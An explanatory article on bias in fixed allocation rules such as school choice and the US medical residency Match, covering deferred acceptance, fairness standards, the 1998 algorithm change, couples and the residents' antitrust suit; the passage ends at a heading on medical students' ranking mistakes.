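# Bias in matching and allocation rules: how fixed procedures can favour some groups of applicants

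## What allocation rules are and when an advantage counts as bias

An allocation rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that turns preferences, priorities and lottery numbers into an assignment of scarce places. School districts use such rules to place children in schools, medical authorities use them to send new doctors to hospitals, and the US government uses one to ration work visas for skilled foreigners. Officials or economists write the rules, which are not learned from data, and a computer carries them out. The same inputs always produce the same assignment.

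A fixed allocation rule can still favour one group of applicants over another. It may let one side of the market make the offers, fill some seats before others, or reward families who know how to fill in the form. An even-handed rule may also rely on scores that favour one group. Critics call all of these bias, while defenders tend to reply that the rule treats everyone alike. Both can be right, because a rule can treat everyone alike in some senses but not in others.

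### Why some places have no price

Most markets ration by price. When too many people want something, the price rises until some of them give up. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable matching* (2012), written for the economics prize that went to Lloyd Shapley and Alvin Roth, points to cases where price can't be used this way. Many schools and universities are not allowed to charge fees, and ethical objections rule out paying for transplant organs, but the seats and kidneys still have to be allocated. Economists call a market a matching market when it pairs people with places and price alone does not decide who gets what.

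Matching can go badly when participants arrange it among themselves. In the 1940s US hospitals competed for scarce medical students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes several years before graduation, when students had not yet shown their ability or decided which branch of medicine they wanted. Hospitals also set short deadlines, so students had to answer before they knew what other offers they might get. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962, reprinted 2013) starts from a milder form of this problem. If a college with 100 places admits only its 100 best applicants, some will go elsewhere, so it has to guess how many extra offers to make. An applicant who has one offer and is on the waiting list at a better college has to decide whether to accept the offer without knowing if the better college will admit them.

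Around 2000, the public lottery office in Columbus, Ohio, made school offers one at a time and gave each family three days to answer. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez noted in *School Choice* (2003) that, under this system, two students could each hold an offer from the other's favourite school. Neither would know whether a better offer was coming, so both would accept and end up worse off than if they had swapped.

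A central procedure avoids the guessing by collecting all the information first and then assigning all the places at once. Each applicant submits a preference list, which ranks the places they would accept. Each school, hospital or other programme states its capacity and has an ordering of the applicants. Lottery numbers usually break any ties in that ordering. The result is a matching, in which every applicant gets one place or none and no programme exceeds its capacity.

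The programme's ordering of applicants can reflect either its own preferences or priorities set by law. A hospital has its own preferences about whom to hire. A public school, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez stress, is there for students to use, and state or local law sets its priorities, for instance for children who live within walking distance or have a sibling at the school. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the politics differ because a priority is a public decision that people can challenge.

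### Two procedures

Gale and Shapley's procedure is deferred acceptance. In the version where applicants make the proposals, it runs as follows.

1. Every applicant applies to the first programme on their list.
2. Each programme goes through its applicants in order of priority, provisionally holds as many as it has places for, and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected applicant applies to the next programme on their list.
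4. Each programme compares the newcomers with the people it is already holding, keeps the highest-ranked up to its capacity, and rejects the others. Someone it held a round ago can lose the place here.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected applicant has a programme left to try. The provisional places then become final.

Immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism after the city that made it famous, looks similar on paper.

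1. Each programme considers only the applicants who listed it first, and admits them in order of priority until it runs out of places or of such applicants. These admissions are final.
2. Each programme with places left considers the remaining applicants who listed it second, and admits them in the same way. These admissions are final too.
3. The procedure goes on to third choices, fourth choices and so on, until the places or the lists run out.

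Deferred acceptance and immediate acceptance differ only in when an acceptance becomes final. Under deferred acceptance, a late applicant with a strong claim can still displace an earlier one with a weaker claim. Under immediate acceptance, the seat is already taken, so a child with top priority at a school loses it to any child who ranked the school higher. *Comparing School Choice and College Admission Mechanisms* (2020) connects the two procedures through what they count as a strong claim. Under a first-preference-first rule, seats are assigned by deferred acceptance, but some schools first rewrite their priorities so that anyone who ranked the school higher moves ahead of anyone who ranked it lower. When every school does this, the result is the Boston mechanism.

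Economists compare these rules on three properties. The first is stability. An assignment is stable if no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching. Suppose an applicant prefers some programme to the place she got. Then she applied there at an earlier step, and the programme rejected her for people it ranked higher. A programme only replaces applicants with ones it ranks higher, so it also prefers everyone it holds at the end to her.

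Justified envy is the same idea from the applicant's side. An applicant has justified envy when they want a place that went to someone with a weaker claim to it. When every school is full, an outcome is stable if and only if it is free of justified envy. But as *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) notes, an outcome that leaves a position unfilled can be free of justified envy and still unstable, because an empty position has no holder to envy.

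A rule is strategy-proof if no applicant can gain by submitting a false preference list. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants when the applicants propose, but immediate acceptance is not. Under immediate acceptance, a family whose favourite school is very popular may do better to list a safer second favourite first, because if their favourite rejects them, the second may already be full.

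Deferred acceptance strictly respects priorities, which can leave some students worse off and nobody better off. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez illustrate this with three students and three one-seat schools. Two of the students each get the school where they have top priority, but each would rather have the other's. They cannot swap, because the third student also wants one of those two schools and has higher priority there than the student who would move in. Yet the third student ends up at the third school whether or not the other two swap. The same preference and priority lists can also allow several stable matchings, and deferred acceptance picks the one that is best for whichever side proposes.

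### When an advantage is a bias

Allocation rules are designed to favour some applicants over others, so the fact that someone loses out is little evidence of bias. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased when it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others, whether or not anyone intends the result. A credit program that turns down everyone with a long record of unpaid debts is not biased, because it discriminates systematically but on reasonable grounds. A random glitch that turns down one reliable borrower is unfair to that person, but it is not bias because it isn't systematic.

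An unlucky lottery number is therefore not a bias, because the disadvantage isn't systematic. A sibling priority does give a systematic advantage, since every year it helps families who already have a child at the school. Whether that advantage is a bias depends on whether keeping siblings together is a good enough reason for it.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by where they come from. Preexisting bias enters a system from society or from the people who commission it, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because lenders have always done so. Technical bias comes from the system's technical design. Their example is a flawed random-number generator that is used to choose who receives a scarce drug and keeps favouring people near the end of the database. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers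 had in mind. For example, a cash machine that relies on written instructions stops working well when a bank installs it in a district where many people cannot read.

One of the systems they examined was the clearinghouse for US medical residents. More recently, *Gendered Navigation of Advice and Suboptimal Behavior in Matching Algorithms* (Skowronek and He, 2026) found that gaps between men and women in that market can arise under an unbiased algorithm because men and women seek different amounts of advice about it. This finding would probably also fall into the emergent category.

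This scheme helps trace a disadvantage to its source. It helps much less with the key word "unfairly", which Friedman and Nissenbaum explain only as acting on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, use the term "functional blindness" for a rule that ignores group membership. Most allocation rules would meet this requirement, but the paper considers it weak because other inputs can stand in for the group, as a postcode does in a segregated city. American lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule that never mentions the group.

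### Four standards of fairness

One standard asks that the rule respect priorities, so that nobody has justified envy, which means losing a seat they wanted to someone with a weaker claim. According to *Fairness and efficiency for probabilistic allocations with participation constraints* (2019), school districts that had to choose between an outcome free of justified envy and an efficient one have consistently chosen the one free of justified envy. This may be because officials find complaints about such losses hard to answer. *Very Justified Envy* (2026) proposes a weaker standard that forbids only violations where the gap in priority exceeds some threshold, and finds in simulations that a modest threshold gets students into schools they rank noticeably higher. However, those simulations drew preferences and priorities at random and independently of each other, unlike in a city where people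 want the school next door and have priority there. Both versions of the standard take the priorities as given, so a rule can meet them and still be unjust if the priorities are unjust.

A second standard is that a rule should not reward gaming. A rule is strategy-proof if applicants can never do better by misstating their preferences. Strategy-proofness began as a technical property about incentives, but *On fairness of multi-center allocation problems* (2025) also treats it as a fairness property, following the economist Parag Pathak's point that sophisticated students lose their "strategic rents" under such a rule. A parent with time to study the system then has no advantage over one without, provided that both know honesty is best and act on it.

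The other two standards compare groups directly. Conditional parity requires equal chances for applicants who submit identical preference lists, whatever their group:

P(place | group A, list L) = P(place | group B, list L), for every list L.

Group parity drops the condition and requires equal success rates overall:

P(place | group A) = P(place | group B).

Ritov and colleagues call the second one demographic parity and use a famous case to show how much the two can differ. In autumn 1973, the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. When admissions were compared within each department, the gap disappeared and even became a small advantage for women. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. The general definition of conditional parity that Ritov and colleagues give lets the analyst hold any attribute fixed.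 At Berkeley this was the department, and for an allocation rule the natural candidate is the preference list.

In this invented example, a rule meets the first three standards but fails the fourth. Two hundred people apply for training posts, 100 from each of two groups. Two distant cities have one programme each, and each applicant can live in only one of the cities, so they list only one programme. Nobody has a special claim, so a single lottery ranks everyone, and the clearinghouse runs deferred acceptance.

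| Programme | Places | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40% |
| South | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80% |

Everyone a programme rejects has a worse lottery number than everyone it admits, so there is no justified envy. Nobody can gain by submitting a false list, because they could not attend the only other programme. Anyone who lists North has a 40% chance of a place and anyone who lists South has an 80% chance, whichever group they belong to. Yet group A can expect 32 places at North and 16 at South, a success rate of 48%, while group B can expect 8 at North and 64 at South, a success rate of 72%.

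Could the clearinghouse just fix the totals? Filling all 120 places with equal numbers means 60 from each group. Group A can reach 60 only by taking all 40 places at North and having all 20 of its South applicants admitted. Every one of group B's 20 applicants to North must then go without, however good their lottery numbers. Group parity would come at the direct expense of conditional parity. The clearinghouse could have both only by admitting the same share of applicants at each programme. North has room for 40%, so South could admit no more than 40% either, and at least 40 of its 80 places would stand empty. (Doubling the places at North would also solve the problem, if anyone were willing to pay for them.)

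Whether the gap in this example is a bias depends on why the lists differ. If group A simply likes the northern city more, the rule does not seem to be at fault. If its members list North because landlords in the southern city will not rent to them, the assignment reproduces an earlier injustice, and comparing people with identical lists hides it. Ritov and colleagues warn more generally that conditional parity is an empty test when the attribute held fixed is itself a proxy for the group. They also think group parity suits public school admissions, where lotteries are often used to achieve it. But a lottery equalises chances only among people who apply to the same school, so it would not remove differences in where groups apply, like those in this example.

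Now suppose North gives priority to the 20 applicants who already live nearby, all of whom belong to group B. They are certain of a place, and the 80 applicants from group A compete for the 20 places left. Group A's success rate falls to 36% and group B's rises to 84%. The rule still respects priorities and still doesn't reward gaming, but applicants with identical lists no longer have equal chances. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026) uses a narrower requirement, "equal treatment of equals", which compares only students who have both the same relevant preferences and the same priorities. The rule meets this requirement because no one in group A has a neighbour's priority. However, comparing only students with the same priorities assumes that those priorities are legitimate, which is often what is in dispute. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) finds that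 when budgets are extremely tight, a strict hierarchy of priorities by itself creates gaps between population groups, and that weighing the criteria against each other can narrow them.

Groups can also fare differently when their lists are the same and no programme favours either of them. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study colleges that each rank applicants so that every group is proportionately represented at every level. The groups differ in how closely the colleges agree about a given applicant. Suppose each of two colleges has a cutoff that only the top fifth of each group clears. In a group where the two scores are unrelated, the second college gives a student an independent second chance, so the probability of missing both cutoffs is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In a group where both colleges rank everyone identically, a student who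 misses one cutoff always misses the other, so the probability is 80%.

Castera and colleagues prove more generally that, in stable matchings, more of a group's members remain unmatched when colleges' rankings of that group agree more closely. The proof assumes that admission cutoffs fall as agreement rises, which they establish for two colleges and for symmetric markets with more, and check by simulation elsewhere. Ordinary features of admissions can make rankings agree more for one group than for another. In Chile in 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had sibling priority in the central school match, against 15.6% of the others, and a priority that counts at only one school makes a student's rankings agree less. Standardised tests increase agreement for whichever group takes them more often. Auditing each college separately would not reveal the resulting disadvantage, because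 it depends on how the colleges' rankings relate to each other.

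## The US residency match: hospitals or applicants first

Deferred acceptance can produce different stable matchings depending on which side makes the offers, and it favours that side. Until 1998, the clearinghouse that places new doctors in US hospitals let the hospitals make most of the offers. Critics argued for years that this was biased against the doctors. They were right in theory, but when researchers ran both versions on the real preference lists, fewer than one applicant in a thousand got a different place.

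The clearinghouse is the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a private nonprofit, and doctors call its yearly assignment the Match. Medical graduates in the US cannot practise independently until they have done a residency, a period of supervised hospital work that usually lasts three to seven years. In 2025, more than 50,000 applicants registered for the Match, and 6,626 programmes offered 43,237 positions (Dotson and Curtin, *Politicization of Graduate Medical Education*, 2026). The result is binding, and an applicant who backs out can be banned from later matches for one to three years, or permanently, according to *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report that is hostile to the Match but detailed about its history.

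### How students rewrote the first algorithm

The disorder that led to the Match was already a common complaint in the 1930s. *Reflections on a Single Match* (2024) quotes medical educators from the 1930s and 1940s who said the scramble for hospital jobs disrupted courses and caused an "epidemic of worry". In 1945 the medical schools agreed that hospitals should make no offers before a common date. This stopped hospitals from signing students years ahead, but it moved the rush into the hours after the date, when hospitals demanded almost immediate answers. In 1949 the medical schools' association proposed that offers stay open for at least twelve hours, but the American Hospital Association thought that was too long.

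A committee of medical organisations then proposed a central clearinghouse. F. J. Mullin, a dean at the University of Chicago, and John Stalnaker of Stanford produced its first algorithm in 1951. According to the House Judiciary Committee, this algorithm penalised students who put an ambitious choice first, which gave them and the hospitals a reason to make deals outside the system. Students proposed the "Boston Pool Plan", under which a match stayed tentative in case the student got a place higher on their list. They also voted en masse against using Mullin and Stalnaker's version. The organisers gave in and used the students' plan for the first Match in 1952, when hospitals offered 10,400 positions for only about 6,000 graduating seniors.

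The students had in effect devised deferred acceptance a decade before Gale and Shapley published it. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson describe the initial algorithm as the earliest equivalent they know of. But making the matches tentative did not settle whether hospitals or applicants should make the offers.

### Why it pays to propose

In 1975 David Gale wrote to ask the NRMP whether its algorithm gave students or hospitals the better result. Elliott Peranson, the NRMP's mathematical consultant, replied that it was "college-optimal", meaning best for the hospitals. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a blog post that openly takes the critics' side, says the reply stayed private until 2007.

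The NRMP's 1980 directory explained the algorithm with an invented match of eight students and four hospitals. Kevin Jon Williams, then a medical student at Johns Hopkins, worked out for himself that many of those students would have got a better place if the students had made the offers. He and his student co-authors published the finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981, with a much smaller example that is enough to show the problem. It has two students, s1 and s2, and two hospitals, A and B, with one place each.

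| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student s1 | A | B |
| Student s2 | B | A |
| Hospital A | s2 | s1 |
| Hospital B | s1 | s2 |

If the hospitals propose, A makes an offer to s2 and B makes one to s1. Each student has only one offer and holds it, so the procedure stops. Both hospitals get their first choice, and both students get their second.

If the students propose, s1 applies to A and s2 applies to B. Each hospital has one place and one applicant, so it keeps that applicant. Both students now have their first choice, and both hospitals have their second.

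Both outcomes are stable. In the first, s1 would rather be at A, but A has s2, whom it prefers. In the second, A would rather have s2, but s2 is at B and prefers it. Since nobody has justified envy in either outcome, that standard of fairness gives no reason to pick one over the other.

The same advantage exists in every simple market, meaning one without couples or other links between applicants or between jobs. Roth and Peranson (1997) set out the theorem in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*. The procedure always produces the stable matching that is best for the side that proposes and worst for the other side. When applicants propose, for example, no other stable matching would give any of them a place they like better.

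The proof for applicants is short. Call a programme *possible* for an applicant if at least one stable matching puts her there. Suppose a programme does reject an applicant for whom it is possible, and let the first such rejection be programme P rejecting Ana because it has filled up with people it ranks above her. Now take a stable matching in which Ana gets P. At least one of the people P kept, say Ben, must be somewhere else in that matching. Ben applies in order of preference, and no programme that is possible for him has rejected him yet, so he prefers P to wherever this matching puts him. P also prefers him to Ana. Ben and P would therefore both rather have each other, which means the matching isn't stable, a contradiction. So no applicant is ever rejected by a possible programme, and each one ends up at the best of her possible programmes.

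The rural hospitals theorem limits what changing the proposing side can achieve. In a simple market, every stable matching leaves the same applicants unmatched and the same positions empty, so choosing a different stable matching can't send more doctors to rural hospitals that struggle to fill their places.

The reason is easiest to see when every programme has one place. The applicant-best matching gives every applicant at least as good a result as any other stable matching, so anyone who gets a place in some stable matching also gets one there. It gives every programme its worst stable result, so any programme that fills its place there fills it in every stable matching. The applicant-best matching therefore has at least as many matched applicants as any other stable matching, and at most as many filled programmes. Each matched applicant fills one programme, so these two numbers are equal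 within any matching, and the same applicants and programmes must be matched in every stable matching.

The same applicants go unmatched whether hospitals or applicants propose. Group parity is therefore the same under both versions if success means getting any place. The dispute over the Match was about which jobs went to the doctors who would be matched either way.

### The case for calling it biased

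Friedman and Nissenbaum used the old NRMP algorithm as one of their main examples of a biased system. They argued that the order in which it searched for matches favoured hospitals when the two sides' interests conflicted. The algorithm first matched students and hospitals that had ranked each other first. When it found no such pairs, it checked the hospitals' first choices against the students' second choices. In the two-hospital example, the first search finds no matches and the second matches everybody, giving the hospitals their first choices. If the algorithm had instead checked the students' first choices against the hospitals' second choices, the students would have got their first choices.

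The NRMP's defenders replied that the algorithm copied ordinary hiring, where employers make offers and candidates accept or decline them. This explains the original order but is a weak reason to keep it. Medical schools and hospitals had built the clearinghouse because ordinary hiring had failed, and once a computer held both sets of lists, either side could make the offers. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's own scheme, a rule that favours employers because they have always had more power looks like a clear case of preexisting bias.

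Williams also criticised the NRMP for telling students that its algorithm gave them the best possible outcome and that they should rank programmes honestly. When hospitals propose, honest ranking is not always best for applicants. Suppose s1 lists only A. Hospital B makes s1 an offer as before, but s1 now turns it down. B then makes an offer to s2, who prefers B and gives up A's offer. A then makes an offer to s1, who accepts. Because s1 left B off the list, both applicants get their first choice instead of their second.

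Shortening the list can also backfire. If s2had preferred A all along, s2 would have turned B down, A would have stayed full and s1 would have gone without a job. In the original example, s1 still gets a job if only s1 shortens the list, because s2 leaves A as soon as B makes an offer. The Sheriff of Sodium wrongly says that s1 goes unmatched there too. When applicants propose in a simple market, no applicant can gain by misreporting, so the advice to rank honestly is correct. This seems the best argument for the change, because it holds however one weighs the interests of doctors against those of hospitals.

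According to the Sheriff of Sodium, the NRMP responded to the 1981 article by removing the worked example and the detailed description of the algorithm from its material for students. Williams tried for more than a decade to publish a fuller critique before *Academic Medicine* printed one in 1995. This time the consumer group Public Citizen, the American Medical Student Association and the medical student section of the American Medical Association joined in, and they wanted the NRMP to change either the algorithm or its description of it. Medical school advisers began to report that students distrusted the Match and were talking about ways to game it.

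### Couples and other complications

In its defence, the NRMP also argued, correctly, that the theorems applied only to simple markets and that the Match was no longer one. About 4% of applicants in the 1990s applied as couples who wanted jobs near each other. Another 8% to 12% were applying for jobs that began in the second year of training, so they also needed a separate first-year job. Some programmes passed unfilled positions to other programmes, and some wanted an even number of residents.

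Friedman and Nissenbaum treated the handling of couples as a separate bias. In the early years of the Match, few medical students were women, and few students were married to each other. As that changed, the NRMP adapted the algorithm to have each couple name a leading member. The algorithm placed the leading member as if single, then limited the other partner's list to programmes near that first job, however much worse they were. Couples often did worse than two single applicants would have. Friedman and Nissenbaum called this an emergent bias because the algorithm had become unfair to a group that hardly existed when its designers wrote it.

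Couples want to rank pairs of jobs. Alvin Roth, the economist who helped design the present algorithm, notes on his blog Market Design that it allows this. But when couples rank pairs, there may be no stable matching.

In an invented example, Kim and Lee are a couple, Max is single, and City Hospital and County Hospital have one place each. The couple will accept only if Kim gets City and Lee gets County. Max would take either place but prefers City. City ranks Kim above Max, and County ranks Max above Lee.

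1. If the couple have both jobs, Max is free and County would rather have him than Lee, so Max takes County and the couple drop out.
2. City now has an empty place, which Max prefers, so he moves there.
3. County is now empty. Kim and Lee can take both jobs again, because City prefers Kim to Max, and this returns everyone to the start.

Any assignment a clearinghouse announces here will leave someone wanting to break it. Roth and Peranson point out that other theorems can also fail when a market has such links. There may be no stable matching that is best for all applicants, different stable matchings may leave different people without a job, and honest ranking may not always be an applicant's best choice. In practice, the NRMP had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s, although the theory did not guarantee one.

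The old algorithm handled complications in three phases. The first ignored most of them and let programmes make offers, with couples allowed to hold several at once. The second looked for instabilities in the result, and the third repaired them, sometimes by having applicants propose. The NRMP was therefore right that its algorithm was not purely hospital-proposing. But the hospital-proposing phase still made most of the matches, and nobody could tell from theory how much the other phases changed the result. Finding out required running an applicant-proposing algorithm on the actual preference lists, which only the NRMP had.

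### What happened when researchers ran both versions

In autumn 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned Roth and Peranson to design an applicant-proposing algorithm that could handle couples and the other complications, and to compare it with the existing one. Peranson was not neutral, because he was the consultant who had answered Gale's letter and had co-written a reply to Williams that same year.

They used the lists that every applicant and programme had submitted in five matches. The matches of 1993 to 1996 reflected current preferences. They added 1987 to cover a longer period and because it had the lowest share of unmatched US seniors in the data, at 6.0%, compared with 7.5% in 1996.

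Fewer than 0.1% of applicants would have received a different match under the new algorithm, in which applicants propose. That is about 20 people a year at most, in a market of a little over 20,000. Most of the affected applicants would have done better under the new algorithm. About 0.5% of programmes would have been affected, usually by a single resident. Most of these programmes would have done better under the old algorithm, but in 1994 and 1996 slightly more would have done better under the new one.

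In a simple market, no applicant could do worse when applicants propose than when hospitals do, so the exceptions come from the complications of the real market. Suppose the new algorithm moves an applicant up to her first choice, a job that begins in the second year. She now needs a first-year job too, and she takes one from an applicant whom that programme ranked lower. He gets a job lower on his list, while the first-year programme gets an applicant it ranked higher.

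Roth and Peranson also tested how many applicants could have gained by shortening their lists under the old algorithm. The number was almost exactly the same as the number who would have done better with applicants proposing. The theory of simple markets predicts this, since only applicants with a better stable match available can gain from a shorter list. Even they would have needed to know where to cut, because removing one programme too many would have left them without a job.

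The gap was much smaller than in the two-hospital example, where it affects everyone, partly because people tend to agree in their rankings. If all programmes ranked applicants identically and all applicants ranked programmes identically, the best applicants would go to the best programme, the next best to the second, and so on, and there would be only one stable matching. Conflicts like the one between s1 and s2 arise only when people disagree in a particular pattern.

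The other reason, which surprised Roth and Peranson, is the combination of short lists and a large market. In simulations with random, unrelated preferences, the share of applicants with more than one stable match grew with the market when applicants could rank every programme. Real applicants can only rank programmes where they have interviewed. When Roth and Peranson held the length of each list at 15 programmes and let the market grow beyond 10,000 positions, fewer than 0.1% of applicants got a different match when the other side proposed, about the same as in the real data. With about 100 positions and no more than 10 programmes on a list, the figure was about 2%.

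When an applicant turns down an offer in the hope of a better one, the programme goes to the next person on its list. That person may leave another programme to accept, and that programme then has to look for someone else. The applicant who started the chain gains only if it leads a programme she ranked higher to make her an offer. If there are only two hospitals, the chain comes straight back to her, but with thousands of programmes and only 15 on her list, it will usually end elsewhere, for example when an unmatched applicant accepts an offer.

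One obvious objection is that the lists applicants submitted, which Roth and Peranson used, may not have been their true preferences. If applicants under the old system had already been shortening their lists strategically, the two algorithms would give nearly the same result on those lists, and the comparison would hide the real bias. Roth and Peranson replied with the simulated markets, where they knew the true preferences because they had generated them, and the gap was just as small. If large opportunities for gaming existed, they should have appeared in the simulations too. This reply is indirect, since it assumes that the simulated markets resemble the real one closely enough, but it is convincing. The objection also requires thousands of applicants to have guessed correctly where to cut their lists, even though the best length for each list depended on everyone else's.

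The San Francisco Match, a separate clearinghouse that places eye doctors, ran its own comparison after Williams's 1995 article. The Sheriff of Sodium, who has little sympathy for the NRMP, reports that students rarely lost out in that match either. The San Francisco Match still quickly switched to the applicant-proposing version.

In May 1997 the NRMP's board voted to switch to an algorithm that favours applicants, which was first used in the March 1998 match. The old rule was biased in the sense its critics meant, since it resolved conflicts in favour of hospitals year after year for no good reason. But it did much less damage than they feared. If the rate Roth and Peranson measured held from Gale's letter until the change, perhaps a few hundred doctors missed out on a better job. The change also had almost no downside for the system, so it is hard to excuse how long the NRMP took to find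 this out.

### Does the present algorithm ignore applicants?

The argument returned in a different form when Mascarenhas and Puranam (2023), in *Analysis of the medical residency matching algorithm to validate and improve equity*, concluded that the applicant-proposing algorithm still favours programmes and that applicants' rankings do not affect where they match. They had no access to the NRMP's individual lists, so they generated random ones in which each applicant ranked up to 20 programmes and each programme ranked between 60 and 90 applicants. They ran 2,600 simulations with a public software library, then used a regression to see which rankings predicted a match between a given applicant and programme.

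The programme's ranking of the applicant had a strong effect, with a coefficient of −0.447 (negative because a higher number means a worse rank). The applicant's ranking of the programme had a coefficient of 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero. Mascarenhas and Puranam took this as evidence that the algorithm fails to do what the NRMP says it does.

Their own results don't support this. The regression also includes the product of the two rankings, whose coefficient of −0.003 is statistically significant. The 0.009 alone therefore describes only an applicant whom the programme ranks at number zero, and no such applicant exists. For someone the programme ranks thirtieth, the two coefficients combine to about −0.08, so each step down the applicant's own list lowers the odds of matching there by roughly 8%. Earlier simulations in *Comparison of Program-centric vs Student-centric National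 Resident Matching Algorithms* (Mascarenhas, Puranam and Katehakis, 2021) are consistent with this. With 2020 figures, about 14% of applicants got their first choice and 46% got one of their top five. Applicants were clearly more likely to match at their first choice than at their second to fifth choices, which averaged about 8% each.

A regression on rankings also doesn't address Williams's question about which stable matching the rule selects. A programme's ranking has to affect who gets in, or the outcome could not be stable.

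Both papers propose an alternative, immediate acceptance, which gives priority to applicants' rankings, uses programmes' rankings only to break ties, and makes every match final. In the 2021 simulations, it gave 50% of applicants their first choice instead of 14%, while the share who got any place stayed about the same. But in a worked example in the same paper, each of the two programmes loses the applicant it ranked first, and both applicants go unmatched because they had listed those programmes second. Each programme and the applicant it ranked first would be better off matched to each other.

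Applicants would soon learn to put a safe choice first, which is how the 1951 plan went wrong. The simulations don't capture this because they use the same random lists under every rule. *Improving Residency Matching Through Computational Optimization* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It tests a method that optimises everyone's average rank without requiring stability. On lists from 2011 to 2021, the average applicant's match improved from 2.85 to 2.40 on their own list, and programmes did better too. Those lists came from the San Francisco Match, as The Sheriff of Sodium's *Is there a better matching algorithm?* (2025) points out, so applicants had written them for a deferred-acceptance match, and nobody knows what they would have written for an optimiser.

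Random lists also lack most of the features that made Roth and Peranson's gap so small, such as agreement among programmes about which applicants are strong. Without the NRMP's data, Mascarenhas and Puranam could not say how many real applicants would have had a different result under another rule. They are right that outsiders should be able to check. When the NRMP does share its lists, the results are reassuring about the algorithm itself. *Early vs Single Match in the Transition to Residency*, a study of a proposed early round for obstetrics and gynaecology, used the real lists from 2014 to 2021. It first reran the ordinary match and got the same outcome as the NRMP for at least 98.7% of applicants in every year. The rerun did not test whether applicants understand that they should rank honestly under this algorithm.

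### The lawsuit over residents' pay

In May 2002 three former residents sued the NRMP, its sponsoring organisations and 29 teaching hospitals under antitrust law. The case was about wages, though people sometimes cite it as a challenge to the algorithm. According to *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2004), the residents alleged a single conspiracy to hold down pay in three ways: the Match assigned each applicant to one job and so replaced negotiation, accreditation rules made it hard to move to another hospital, and the hospitals shared salary information.

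The residents objected that a doctor receives one binding assignment, on terms the hospital set beforehand, and has no rival offer to bargain with. This is true whether hospitals or applicants propose, so the 1998 change in who proposes did not affect their complaint. They did not claim that the Match was illegal in itself.

The court allowed most of the case to go ahead in February 2004. Two months later Congress passed a law saying that taking part in a residency match does not violate antitrust law and that courts may not admit it as evidence for an antitrust claim. The law still forbids hospitals to agree on pay. But the residents had built their case around the Match, and the court dismissed it in August. The case ended without a ruling on whether the Match lowers pay. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the residents' final petition, as Wayne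 State University's *Supreme Court issues final ruling to end residents lawsuit* (2007) reported.

The House Judiciary Committee's staff think the match holds down residents' pay and want Congress to consider repealing its antitrust exemption. They report that residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, about half the median wage of a nurse practitioner, and that more than 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same salary whatever their specialty. Dotson and Curtin answer that federal funding caps, accreditation bodies and hospital policies shape residents' conditions. They also cite a 2003 comparison by Muriel Niederle and Roth of medical specialties with and without a match, which they say discredits the link between the match and pay. Curtin is the NRMP's chief operating officer, and Roth helped design its algorithm.

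Neither side's evidence settles the matter. If hospitals were suppressing wages, pay would be low and uniform, but the way the government funds residency could also have that effect. The comparison of specialties is more direct evidence, but it covers fellowships, the further training that some doctors do after residency, so it can't show what first-year residents would earn if hospitals had to bid for them. A bill that returned to Congress in April 2025 would repeal the exemption and let the courts hear the argument about pay, while leaving the Match and its algorithm in place.

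## The residency match today: who understands that honest ranking is best

Since applicants became the proposing side in 1998, residency applicants have done best by ranking programmes honestly, but not all of them know this. In an experiment with medical students who had just submitted their real lists, almost a quarter ranked programmes in an order that could only cost them money, and women did so more often than men. The algorithm does not use gender, but its results may be unfair if one group understands it better than another.

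### Why moving a safer programme up doesn't help

Suppose Dana has interviewed at three programmes, A, B and C, and prefers them in that order. A is very competitive and B seemed to like her, so she is tempted to rank B first.

With everyone else's lists fixed, some of the three programmes would take Dana if she listed no other, and the rest would not. Her ranking doesn't affect which ones would. When applicants propose, she gets whichever of the willing programmes she ranked highest. A rejection by A doesn't hurt her at B, because B compares her only with its other applicants and never learns where she ranked it.

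| Programmes that would take Dana | Result of the honest list (A, B, C) | Result of the "safer" list (B, A, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | B |
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A only | A | A |
| B only | B | B |
| C only | C | C |
| None | No place | No place |

The safer list changes the result only when both A and B would take her, and then she gets B instead of A, so it never gets her a place when the honest list would have left her without one. Murphy (2025), in *How the physician residency Match algorithm favors applicants*, quotes Jeanette Calli, an NRMP official, as saying that moving a less preferred programme up "does not change your chance of matching overall". Leaving A off the list also doesn't help, because she loses any chance of A and her chances elsewhere don't improve.

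Honest ranking is always best for applicants in a simple market, and almost always in the real one. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) cites simulations by Roth and Peranson in which between 0 and 9 of the 20,000 to 25,000 applicants each year could have gained by submitting a false list.

### How many medical students get it wrong

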